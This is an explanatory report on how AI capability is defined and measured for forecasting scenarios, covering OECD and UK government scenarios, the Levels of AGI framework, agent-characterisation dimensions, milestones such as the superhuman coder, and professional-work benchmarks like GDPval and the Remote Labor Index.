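# Defining and measuring AI capability for forecasting scenarios

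## Capability, scenarios and the three usual axes

In artificial intelligence (AI), capability means what a system can achieve when someone competent sets it up. People who plan for AI's future need to describe it because much of what concerns them, such as jobs, cyberattacks and medical research, depends partly on what systems will be able to do in 2030 or 2035. Capability has no agreed unit like the megawatt for a power station's output. Researchers instead have scores from many tests, which go out of date within a few years. They therefore usually describe capability along a few axes, most often three: how well a system does a given task, how wide a range of tasks it can do, and how long and independently it can work.

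### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a description of a possible future that planners use to test their plans. It need not have a probability, unlike a forecast, which states what someone expects to happen and ideally how likely it is. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. The UK's Government Office for Science also leaves likelihoods out of *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

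*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the same office's handbook for civil servants, gives the standard reason for using scenarios. Most forecasting models project past trends forward. The forecaster can vary an assumption, such as economic growth, to get high, middle and low figures, but the model still assumes that the system works in one fixed way, and that assumption becomes less reliable the further ahead one looks. Scenario writers vary that assumption too. The office's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* illustrates the method with two open questions: whether the UK leads or follows in innovation, and whether nations are open or closed to each other. Combining the possible answers gives four scenarios, and a policy that works in all four is a safer choice than one that depends on a particular scenario.

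The office also holds that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by gathering more data or calculating probabilities. That seems too strong for AI. Hobbs and colleagues themselves extrapolated past trends to make their scenarios concrete, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, used scenarios and forecasts together. Forecasts help people who must commit to one outcome, but most governments need plans that hold up under several, and scenarios help them make those plans.

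The range of possible AI capability is very wide. On evidence up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues could not rule out either a plateau at about the level of that time or systems that broadly surpass people by 2030. By June 2026, the UK scenarios had a higher minimum, with even the slowest including systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The scenarios include no new UK government policy, so that readers can test their own policies against them. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, used three of the five scenarios, all with advanced AI, to look for points where its current strategies would fail.

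### Tasks, benchmarks and what counts as the system

A task is a specific piece of work, such as translating a given contract into Polish, with some way of telling success from failure. The term doesn't cover general abilities, such as being good at languages. Many writers consider only cognitive tasks, meaning work with information rather than physical work.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A score alone means little to an outsider, so researchers often compare it with a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, including industrial engineering and nursing. Expert graders compared AI systems' outputs with human ones and judged the leading system's work to be as good as or better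 than the human work in 47.6% of cases.

The result of comparing an AI system with people depends on who the people are and what help they have. "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), compares systems only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would leave out people who cannot read it. The paper leaves open whether the people may use tools, and suggests that this depends on the task. For example, someone who wants to know whether a self-driving car is safe enough learns little from comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids, because hardly anyone would be choosing between those two.

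Capability belongs to the whole AI system, which consists of a model and usually a scaffold. The model is the trained program at the core. The scaffold is software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an external calculator that improves a model's performance in mathematics. Two teams can therefore test the same model with different scaffolds and honestly report different results.

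This is why the definition specifies competent set-up. Morris and colleagues judged that the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw at "Expert" level, but most users got worse results because they struggled to word their requests. Skilled users sold good prompts to others. For a scenario several years out, the higher level is probably the better guide, since people learn and interfaces improve. But deciding what counts as "competent" takes judgement, and a tester who puts in little effort will understate what a system can do.

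A frontier system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The Government Office for Science wrote *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in 2023. It treated GPT-4 as a frontier model and warned that what counts as frontier would change. A statement about "the frontier in 2030" therefore refers to the most capable systems of 2030, which may share little with the ones its author had in mind.

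### Capability, adoption and impact

Adoption is how far people and organisations use a system, and for what. Impact is what changes as a result, in wages, output, accidents or anything else. Capability, adoption and impact should be kept separate, though writers often conflate them, because a capable system may not be widely used. The general-purpose systems on sale in 2026 can pass professional exams in law and medicine and write working software from a plain-language request. Yet the Government Office for Science estimates that around one in four firms use AI, and within those firms fewer than a third of employees use it.

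Some of the causes have little to do with the technology. Law and liability hold firms back, and so does a preference for human advice. In one study that the office cites, 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even where AI advice was rated higher for quality. Adoption also varies by country. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably remains below 10%. Differences in capability may explain part of this gap. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI systems reason markedly worse in languages with little training data, so some of those non-users may face a less capable system than a user in London does.

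Impact needs to be separated from adoption because the same amount of use can have different effects. A firm that gives every clerk an AI assistant may keep its clerks and process more claims, or it may dismiss half of them. The first set of UK scenarios included job losses in adoption, and the 2026 set separated the two for this reason.

Definitions of advanced AI also often mix capability with deployment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the field's name for a system about as capable as people across most tasks. OpenAI's charter describes it as outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that this seems to require someone to deploy the system and collect the value, when a capable system might go unused for legal, ethical or social reasons. They would instead judge a system by what it is able to do.

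According to the OECD (2025) summary of an expert meeting that March, some members doubted that anyone could draw policy lessons from capability without considering the surrounding economy and politics. Others wanted a narrow scope to keep the scenarios rigorous. As a compromise, the group discussed describing technical capability first and then adding deployment. The order matters because if a scenario for 2030 specifies only that few jobs are lost, readers cannot tell whether the systems were weak or firms were slow to adopt them. A government would prepare quite differently for those two cases.

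### Three systems, three axes

Suppose a planner has to compare three systems. The first examines X-ray images of aircraft welds and does nothing else. The second is an office assistant that handles letters, schedules, simple accounts and a hundred other tasks tolerably well. The third moves company records from old databases to new ones and can keep working for days. The planner has tested all three on 200 kinds of task and compared their results with those of people who do such work for a living.

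| System | Performance on its main work | Breadth: kinds of task, of 200, done at least as well as the median skilled worker | Autonomy: longest stretch it can work without human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld reader | Better than every inspector tested | 1 | Under a minute |
| Office assistant | About the median worker | 120 | One hour |
| Database mover | Better than 70% of specialists | 3 | Four days |

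Performance is how well a system does a given task or kind of task. Breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches a stated level of performance; many writers call this generality. Autonomy is how far it pursues a goal without human direction or correction.

Users could reasonably disagree about which system is the most capable. An aircraft manufacturer would choose the weld reader, a small firm with one overworked administrator would choose the office assistant, and a bank with forty years of old records has good reason to prefer the third system. One system indisputably outranks another only if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one, and no pair in the table meets that condition. An improved office assistant that handled 130 kinds of task, did better work and could work unsupervised for two hours would clearly outrank its predecessor, so progress can be unambiguous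 even where comparison between rivals is not. To rank the original three, the planner must decide how many extra kinds of task are worth one extra day of unsupervised work, which the test results do not determine.

The axes also depend on one another. If the planner raises the performance bar for counting tasks from the median worker to the top tenth of workers, the office assistant might fall from 120 kinds of task to five and the database mover to none, while the weld reader would still have its one. A breadth figure is therefore close to meaningless without its performance bar. The same is true of the length of work a system can sustain, which researchers commonly state as a time horizon, measured in the hours a person would need, at a stated success rate.

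The first two rows have real counterparts. Morris and colleagues classify AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish as narrow but superhuman. In September 2023 they rated the leading chatbots as competent at writing short essays and simple code but weaker at most other tasks.

Autonomy differs from the other axes because the word covers three different facts. The four days in the table describe the database mover's ability. If the bank requires a manager to approve each hour's work, its permitted autonomy is one hour. If the logs record staff interrupting it every afternoon, that is observed practice, which may match neither figure. The Government Office for Science defines autonomy as the ability to operate without direct human oversight. Morris and colleagues treat it mainly as a choice about how people and machines work together, which greater capability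 makes possible but does not determine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways to settle claims about AGI, credits them for being explicit about this.

### Why "human-level" is too vague

In summary, the UK middle scenario is that AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030. Two readers could accept this and still picture different systems, one that passes 51 of every 100 tasks and one that passes 95. Even if they agree on 60, they may disagree on which 60, because two systems can each pass 60 tasks out of 100 and have only 20 in common. One system might write, calculate and program, while the other negotiates, plans and manages people. A retraining scheme that suits the first would fail badly if the second arrived.

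The phrase is as vague about which people it means as it is about which tasks. Elsewhere in the same document, the middle course has AI matching "an average human" at most cognitive tasks and automating most of what a remote worker could do. Those are different claims. The average person cannot prepare a set of company accounts, so a system that equals the average person at accountancy has achieved almost nothing, whereas one that equals the average accountant could change the profession. Morris and colleagues found the same two gaps, "what tasks?" and "which people?", in an older and influential definition of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects other definitions, including one that requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence and another that requires every human cognitive skill at a level above the smartest humans.

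The trouble is greater because AI systems improve unevenly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described leading systems that answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Members of the OECD's expert group said that, in scenarios, systems at the same level could have many different combinations of capabilities, and their effects would depend on which capabilities were present. Existing tests also cannot yet settle what a phrase like "human-level" covers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that they miss part of the breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

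Broad wording has advantages. Ministers and officials remember it, and the UK scenarios are deliberately broad so that every department can adapt them. A scenario doesn't have to be right, but it does have to describe one specific future, or two departments will test their plans against different futures and believe they have compared results. The annex to the UK scenarios partly fixes this by saying that the middle course includes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. Readers can picture such tasks, dispute the forecast, and check in 2030 whether AI can do them.

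### From words to measurements

Building or judging a description of that kind involves a series of decisions. The builder first chooses the dimensions, then decides how to score performance on a task and how to measure breadth across many. The next step is to estimate the length of task that a system can complete and decide how far to trust the estimate. Autonomy and long-range planning need their own measures. The builder must also decide whether learning, physical skill, speed and cost deserve separate axes, and whether to report the scores separately or combine them into a single number. The builder can specify levels for a future year, in terms that someone else can check when the year arrives, only after making these decisions.

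## Choosing which dimensions to use

### The OECD's proposal and its critics

On 17 March 2025 the OECD's expert group on AI futures met online to plan a set of capability scenarios. Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery, one of the group's three co-chairs, proposed four scenarios for 2035: a plateau, an incremental advance, a substantial advance and a transformative advance. Each would describe AI on three dimensions: performance on specific tasks, the range of tasks, and continual learning, which is a system's ability to keep acquiring knowledge or skill after its developer has released it.

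Participants generally liked the approach and agreed that the four levels covered the plausible range, but some wondered how to tell an incremental advance from a substantial one. Several also objected that the scenarios ran in a largely straight line from less to more capable AI. Futures could differ in other ways, such as how reliable systems are, how much agency they have or how well they follow human values. If performance, range and learning all rise together from each scenario to the next, the three dimensions distinguish the scenarios no better than one would, and no scenario describes a system that is excellent at a few tasks but useless at the rest.

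Other comments concerned what the dimensions should include. One expert asked whether performance in robotics belonged under task-specific performance, and another suggested counting how quickly a system completes a task. Participants criticised continual learning the most. They pointed out that developers regularly update their models anyway, and that these updates could have many of the same effects as a system that learned by itself. A law firm, for example, may not care whether its AI assistant learned about a new ruling from the firm's own work or from a developer's update. Participants suggested replacing continual learning with "agency, autonomy or long-time horizon planning".

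These are different things, so anyone who adopts the suggestion has to decide which of the three to measure. A chess program pursues its objective without help, but it doesn't plan beyond the end of the game. An assistant that can plan a six-month office move may still have to ask a manager before each booking. In the same meeting's session on agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions as well as answer questions, some experts wanted to distinguish agency from autonomy. Others said that AI systems had always had agency, in the sense of pursuing objectives, and that the real change was their access to new kinds of action, such as sending emails and modifying files.

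Hobbs and colleagues later wrote scenarios for the OECD that keep four levels but name them by pace: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. A planner can check a pace against the past more easily than a level described as "substantial". Hobbs and colleagues took their capability categories from the OECD's own set of nine indicators.

### One axis, two or four

Each extra dimension multiplies the futures a scenario writer has to consider. For its 2023 scenarios, the UK Government Office for Science began with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them under five headings, one of which was capability. It gave each heading two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 2⁵ = 32 possible futures. It removed the combinations that made little sense, which left 13, and experts voted on those to help choose the final five. If the office had split capability into performance, breadth and autonomy,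 it would have had seven headings and 128 futures to start from. It admitted that two outcomes per heading was unrealistic, and put the detail back when it wrote the scenarios.

The office therefore put capability on a single axis that combined several dimensions. It defined capability as the range of tasks a system can perform and its proficiency at them, which are already two dimensions. Systems at the low end answer one request at a time under human oversight and do not improve themselves. At the high end is an early form of AGI that acts without human input, even in the physical world, improves itself and sets its own goals. A system that could do most office work but could not improve itself or act in the physical world would fall somewhere between the two, and the axis gives no way to decide where.

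In 2026, the Government Office for Science kept capability as a single axis, now with five points, and listed eight sub-questions under it. One covers both generality and autonomy. Others cover continual learning, the physical world and the automation of AI research. The list also includes computing power, data, algorithmic efficiency and the convergence of AI with other technologies, which are mostly causes of capability. The office had moved constraints on AI development under this heading because it saw a more direct correlation with capability. Including causes helps a writer explain why progress slowed, but it doesn't describe the systems of 2030, because two systems with equal abilities are equally capable even if one took ten times the computing power to train.

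Morris and colleagues used two dimensions and set out their reasons. They compared nine existing definitions of AGI, starting with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. Consciousness and humanlike thinking therefore don't matter.
2. Require both generality and performance. A chatbot that will attempt any mathematics problem but often gets the answer wrong has range without enough performance.
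3. Count cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skill adds to a system's generality, but a system can qualify without it.
4. Judge potential, whether or not anyone has deployed the system.
5. Test systems on tasks that people value in real life, even where these are harder to score automatically.
6. Describe a path with levels along it instead of a single finish line.

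The resulting grid has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. The examples below are the paper's approximate early ratings, and those in the general column are especially out of date.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
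| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent system may be Expert at some of them. This framework treats learning as part of what qualifies a system as general, whereas the OECD proposal made it a separate dimension. Autonomy has its own scale outside the grid.

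The grid measures performance in percentiles but classes generality only as narrow or general. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make up the range, whether some are compulsory, and what share a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%. A system that could do 90 of the 200 kinds of task in the earlier example would fit neither category well.

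In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) asked what oversight different AI agents need. They looked for what seven definitions of an agent have in common and arrived at four dimensions: autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction; efficacy, an agent's ability to perceive and change its surroundings; goal complexity; and generality. Goal complexity is low for turning off a light and high for choosing the right interest rate for a national economy, which involves many competing subgoals. They used their own judgement to grade four systems from 0 to 5 on each dimension.

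| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Performance has no separate column. The Levels of AGI grid puts AlphaGo at or above the 99th percentile of skilled players, but here it would get much the same grades as an amateur-strength program that played Go unaided. That may be acceptable for a regulator deciding how closely to watch an agent, because neither program can do much harm. But a health ministry wondering whether it will need fewer radiologists has to know how well the system reads scans.

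### Milestones instead of axes

Some forecasters instead predict when AI will reach a single described achievement, or milestone. RAND Europe (2025) used AGI in its study of Europe's preparedness, defining it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Another common milestone is a system that can replace a remote worker, and some of the UK scenarios use a version of it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers narrower milestones about programming.

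*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives an unusually exact definition of one of these, the "superhuman coder". An AI company has reached it when 5% of its computing budget could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent on average completing the coding work in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 agents, which together would match the coding output of 180,000 engineers as good as its best. The agents must be able to handle coding in any researcher's specialism, but they need not have research ideas or decide which experiments matter.

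Besides being simple, milestones cover requirements that axes miss because nobody thought to list them. To replace a remote bookkeeper, a system has to do the accounts, notice when an invoice looks odd, remember what the client said in March and cope when the accounting software changes. A gap in any of these can make high scores on the others worthless. The milestone "can replace a remote bookkeeper" includes all of them, along with any requirements nobody has named yet. Lifland and Jurkovic explicitly allowed for such omissions. When Lifland estimated how much more progress AI needed to reach the superhuman coder milestone, he added about five and a half months for difficulties not on the list.

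A milestone is also more closely tied to a consequence that people care about. Lifland and Jurkovic chose theirs because they expect AI progress to speed up substantially once a company reaches it. It is much less obvious what a minister should do if told that AI is now Expert at 120 of 200 kinds of task. Milestones also make changes of view easy to report. According to AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the group's forecasters moved his median date for a related milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Readers can understand that change without knowing how the underlying tests work.

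It is difficult to estimate when a milestone will be reached, and breaking it into dimensions can help. Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder. One started from systems that had mastered a test of AI research engineering, then estimated how long it would take to close each remaining gap: longer tasks, larger bodies of code, work without ready-made feedback, several interacting projects, specialised knowledge, and cost and speed. Most of these gaps are dimensions of capability. In April 2025 Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while a small group of professional forecasters gave 2033. The estimates for each gap show where they disagreed, which the two dates alone do not. Lifland expected the gap for work without ready-made feedback to take six months to close at the 2024 rate of progress, and the forecasters expected about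 18. The forecasters were more optimistic than Lifland about longer tasks.

The other method extended the trend in the length of task that AI can complete, so the forecasters had to estimate what length would amount to a superhuman coder. Lifland's median was tasks that take a person ten years, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half. They had written the definition of a superhuman coder together, but their estimates of the task length an AI would have to handle in a test to meet it differed by a factor of 80.

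Even with exact wording, it is unclear which tasks the milestone covers. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a critique of the forecast, accepts that the definition leaves research priorities to humans. But it argues that even a fixed assignment, such as making one piece of code run faster, requires choosing an approach, dividing the work among agents and combining the results. Whether that counts as coding or prioritising is debatable, and the answer could change the forecast date considerably.

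The group's newer milestone, the automated coder, avoids some of this because it is defined by a company's choice. AI Futures says the leading AI company has reached it when the company would "rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding". This compares AI alone with humans alone, so a company past the milestone might still gain a good deal from keeping its engineers to work alongside the AI. A labour ministry that took the milestone to mean mass redundancies among programmers could be preparing for layoffs that don't happen.

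Broader milestones lose even more detail. The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to focus too much on AGI, partly because AI could transform society well before anyone reaches it. A scenario defined only as "no AGI by 2030" could describe a standstill or a decade's worth of upheaval. Morris and colleagues also placed several existing definitions of AGI on their grid and found them up to three rows apart. The view that the chatbots of mid-2023 were already AGI falls at Emerging, while OpenAI's definition is closer to Exceptional.

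That exercise suggests that a milestone works well as a named point on a set of axes, provided its author states the performance, breadth and other conditions it requires. Readers who want one date can use the name, and those who need to check whether the milestone has been reached, or who care about the years before it, can use the conditions.

### Four tests for an axis

A scenario's axes should help readers tell futures apart and plan for them. The designs above run into four problems, and each problem suggests a test for choosing axes.

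Each axis should be independent of the others, meaning that two systems can differ on it while matching on the rest. Axes can meet this condition and still be correlated. The Government Office for Science says in its glossary that scenario axes should be independent, and it generally assumes that more capable AI will lead to wider adoption. These positions are compatible because it also accepts that high capability could coexist with low adoption, and one plausible exception is enough to justify separate axes.

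The four graded systems give a rough check on whether the dimensions vary separately. AlphaGo and the Waymo car both score higher than ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy and lower for generality, which counts against the UK's decision to put the two in one sub-question. AlphaGo also scores lower than ChatGPT-3.5 for goal complexity, so autonomy and goal complexity can differ too, even though the OECD participants had offered autonomy and long-range planning, which corresponds to goal complexity, as near-alternatives. Only efficacy and goal complexity never rank two of the systems in opposite orders. Four systems chosen as illustrations can't prove much, though, and these two dimensions can also differ. For example, a program that opens a dam's gates when the water reaches a certain height has a very simple goal but a large effect on the valley below.

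Dimensions that can vary independently must also do so in the scenarios. The OECD's original three dimensions would qualify as independent. A spam filter that updates itself with every reported message learns continually but does only one task, and a chatbot can do many tasks without learning anything between releases. Scenarios in which all three dimensions rise together would make no use of that independence.

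People should also be able to observe a system's value on each axis, preferably by testing the system. Performance meets this requirement best because a tester can give the same task to a system and to a group of skilled adults. Generality is harder to test. Morris and colleagues point out that failing one common human task is enough to show that a system has not reached a given level, but nobody can list every task that a general system might face. They propose a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, and would accept a pass on most of it as good enough for practical purposes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy grades depend on phrases such as "critical determinations", which two assessors could easily interpret differently.

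Some milestones are easier to check than others. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed one that is easy to check, which is whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The automated coder milestone is much harder, since no company is likely to have to choose between all its engineers and all its AI. AI Futures admits that it is unclear what length of task would correspond to this milestone, or whether any finite length would. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, but even the current uplift is uncertain. One forecaster's median estimate in summer 2026 was a factor of two, based on evidence that ranged from 1.04, the low end of a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards, to an average of four in a survey of Anthropic's own staff. Estimates based on task length, uplift and company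 revenue still gave similar dates for the automated coder. AI Futures found this mildly encouraging, but allowed that its forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views when they chose the inputs.

A capability axis should describe the system itself. The system's effects, the causes of its capability, and the permissions people give it belong elsewhere in the scenario. Revenue is therefore unsuitable, because a company can earn more by raising its margins or devoting more of its computing power to customers, without its systems becoming more capable. The UK's 2026 design correctly places the autonomy people grant to AI under adoption, but it still places computing power and data, which are causes, under capability.

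Efficacy is the hardest case. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it by combining how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, reached only through people, or physical. In effect they add the two, so an agent with minor effects in the physical world, one with moderate effects through people and one with complete control of a simulation all score 3. They note that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. Grading this way is useful to a regulator looking at a particular deployment, but it would be confusing in a scenario about the frontier, because the score would rise whenever a customer connected an existing system to a pump or a bank account. Tools in the scaffold count towards capability, but machinery or money that someone then gives the system belongs with deployment.

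Finally, an axis should affect what readers would do. If a reader would make the same plans for two scenarios that differ only on one axis, that axis can be dropped. The OECD participants made this kind of complaint about continual learning, since frequent updates might leave a government with much the same problems to solve as continual learning would. Milestones meet this test particularly well because the people who write them usually start from a decision or a consequence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's properties meet it well for regulators, who may need only to review a tightly limited agent periodically, but may need to monitor a highly autonomous one continuously and have a way to override it.

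The choice of dimensions depends on who will use the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care used only the UK scenarios with advanced AI because its strategic question was how the health and care system would deploy such AI, govern it and get value from it. That simplified the exercise, but the department did not test its plans against the scenarios in which AI progress slows. A body that funds hospital software for ten years would need to include those scenarios.

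Performance and breadth pass all four tests for most readers, although breadth needs a much finer scale than "narrow" or "general". The best candidate for a third axis is the ability to carry out long tasks without human help. It can vary independently of performance and breadth, it is a property of the system, and it matters to anyone deciding how much supervision to pay for. It can also be measured, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from the time people need for comparable tasks.

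## Scoring performance on a task

Performance is the easiest axis to test, but a score still depends on decisions the tester makes beforehand. The tester needs a reference point, such as an answer key or the work of a group of people, and a rule for what counts as success. The tester also has to limit the tools, attempts and computing power the system may use.

### Reference points and comparison groups

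With an answer key, the tester can report the share of tasks that the system gets right. This score is easy to calculate and repeat, but it depends on how hard the tasks are. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported a best score of 12% on a new test of professional work in fields such as chip design and law. Two months earlier, the best model had scored 97.6% on one of the hardest mathematics tests. Each test's designers chose how difficult to make it, so the gap doesn't mean that AI is eight times better at mathematics than at professional work.

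A percentile compares a system with people who attempt the same tasks. Morris and colleagues define their performance levels this way, with Competent starting at the 50th percentile, Expert at the 90th and Exceptional at the 99th. Percentiles are expensive to measure, since identifying the 99th requires results from at least a hundred skilled people. They also can't measure further progress once a system beats everyone in the group.

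Many kinds of work, such as reports and designs, have no answer key. A tester can instead show an expert two pieces of work, one by a person and one by an AI system, and ask which is better. The share of comparisons the AI system wins is loosely related to a percentile. If its work beats a randomly chosen professional's half the time, the system is somewhere near the median of that group.

Both human comparisons depend heavily on who is in the group. Suppose an AI system scores 70 out of 100 on a bookkeeping exam that 1,000 adults also take. Of these adults, 100 have kept books at some point, including 20 practising accountants. Everyone who isn't an accountant scores below 70, and so do five of the accountants.

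| Comparison group | People in the group | People scoring below the system | Percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,000 | 985 | 98.5th | Expert |
| Adults who have kept books | 100 | 85 | 85th | Competent |
| Practising accountants | 20 | 5 | 25th | Emerging |

The same exam result corresponds to three different levels, depending on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues restrict the comparison to skilled adults, which rules out the top row but leaves the choice between the other two open, because the treasurer of a tennis club arguably has the skill too. A scenario that predicts "expert-level accounting" should therefore name the group, for example accountants with at least five years in practice.

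### Two tests of professional work

Hobbs and colleagues cite GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of precisely specified office tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks from their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). In each task, the system receives a request, often with reference files, and has to return a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For the main results, experts in the relevant occupation compared AI and human work on 220 of the tasks, spending an average of over an hour on each comparison. The files were unlabeled, but style sometimes revealed a model, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

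Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first round, at 47.6%. Brand and Burnham (2026) reported in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the best score in February 2026 was 74%, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a score of 84.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that April.

Hobbs and colleagues interpret the original 47.6% as near parity with people. This is slightly generous because the figure counts ties as wins for the AI. If 14% of comparisons end in ties, two equally good workers will each win 43% and score 57%. Counting ties as wins can also hide differences between systems. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting scored 71%, but Pro won outright in 60% of comparisons and GPT-5.2 in only 50%.

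*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects, collected mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. One project requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

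The best agent in the first round, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. These were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, so its score by value was 1.2%. In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best score had risen to 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved this score on 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard now gives it 15.8%.

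| Date | Best GDPval score | Best Remote Labor Index score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Latest | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the bottom row understates the frontier at the end of 2026.

### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Most of the difference probably comes from the type of work. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, whereas the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of freelance projects that produce visual or audio work, such as floor plans, videos and music. Mazeika and colleagues needed work that evaluators could inspect in a web browser, so they left out back-end programming, where AI would probably have done better. The early successes on the index were mainly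 in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. The failures included corrupt files, a house that changed shape from one view to the next, and eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Brand and Burnham also point to task length to explain the gap between the two tests. A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and a freelance project takes 29. Models did do worse on longer GDPval tasks, but in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, their success on freelance projects stayed level or rose slightly as the human working time increased. A model may take minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours, yet it can fail to transcribe a short piece of music. Length therefore looks like a weak explanation for the gap, and the finding is a problem for measuring capability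 by task length alone.

Both tests leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. The worker never has to find out what the client wants, negotiate with a colleague or track down an important file. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble inferring the missing context.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks closer to its own daily work, where a model has to gather context for itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in a later round, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

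A labour ministry could use GDPval to estimate how much well-defined paperwork an employee might hand over to AI. The Remote Labor Index is much more useful for a question about freelance designers. Brand and Burnham expect that people would keep their jobs even if AI scored near-perfectly on these tests, but would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

### Automatic tests, AI judges and human review

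Software tasks take the least effort to score, because a tester can run the program against a set of automatic tests. However, these tests cover only what somebody thought to check. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such tests with a broader review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from open-source software projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. When METR reviewed code that had passed, it found none that a project's maintainers could have accepted without changes. The code often did its main job but had problems such as missing documentation, too few tests of its own or poor style. The same work could therefore score 38% or zero, depending on whether it was judged by the automatic tests or by the maintainers' standards.

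A rubric, or list of points to check, allows automatic scoring of work that a computer can't simply run. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics and found that a design could satisfy every item yet still fall short of professional standards, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgement instead.

Human judgement is slow and costly, so testers would like to use AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the 3.3% that human evaluators had given. They then tried it on two newer models:

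| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

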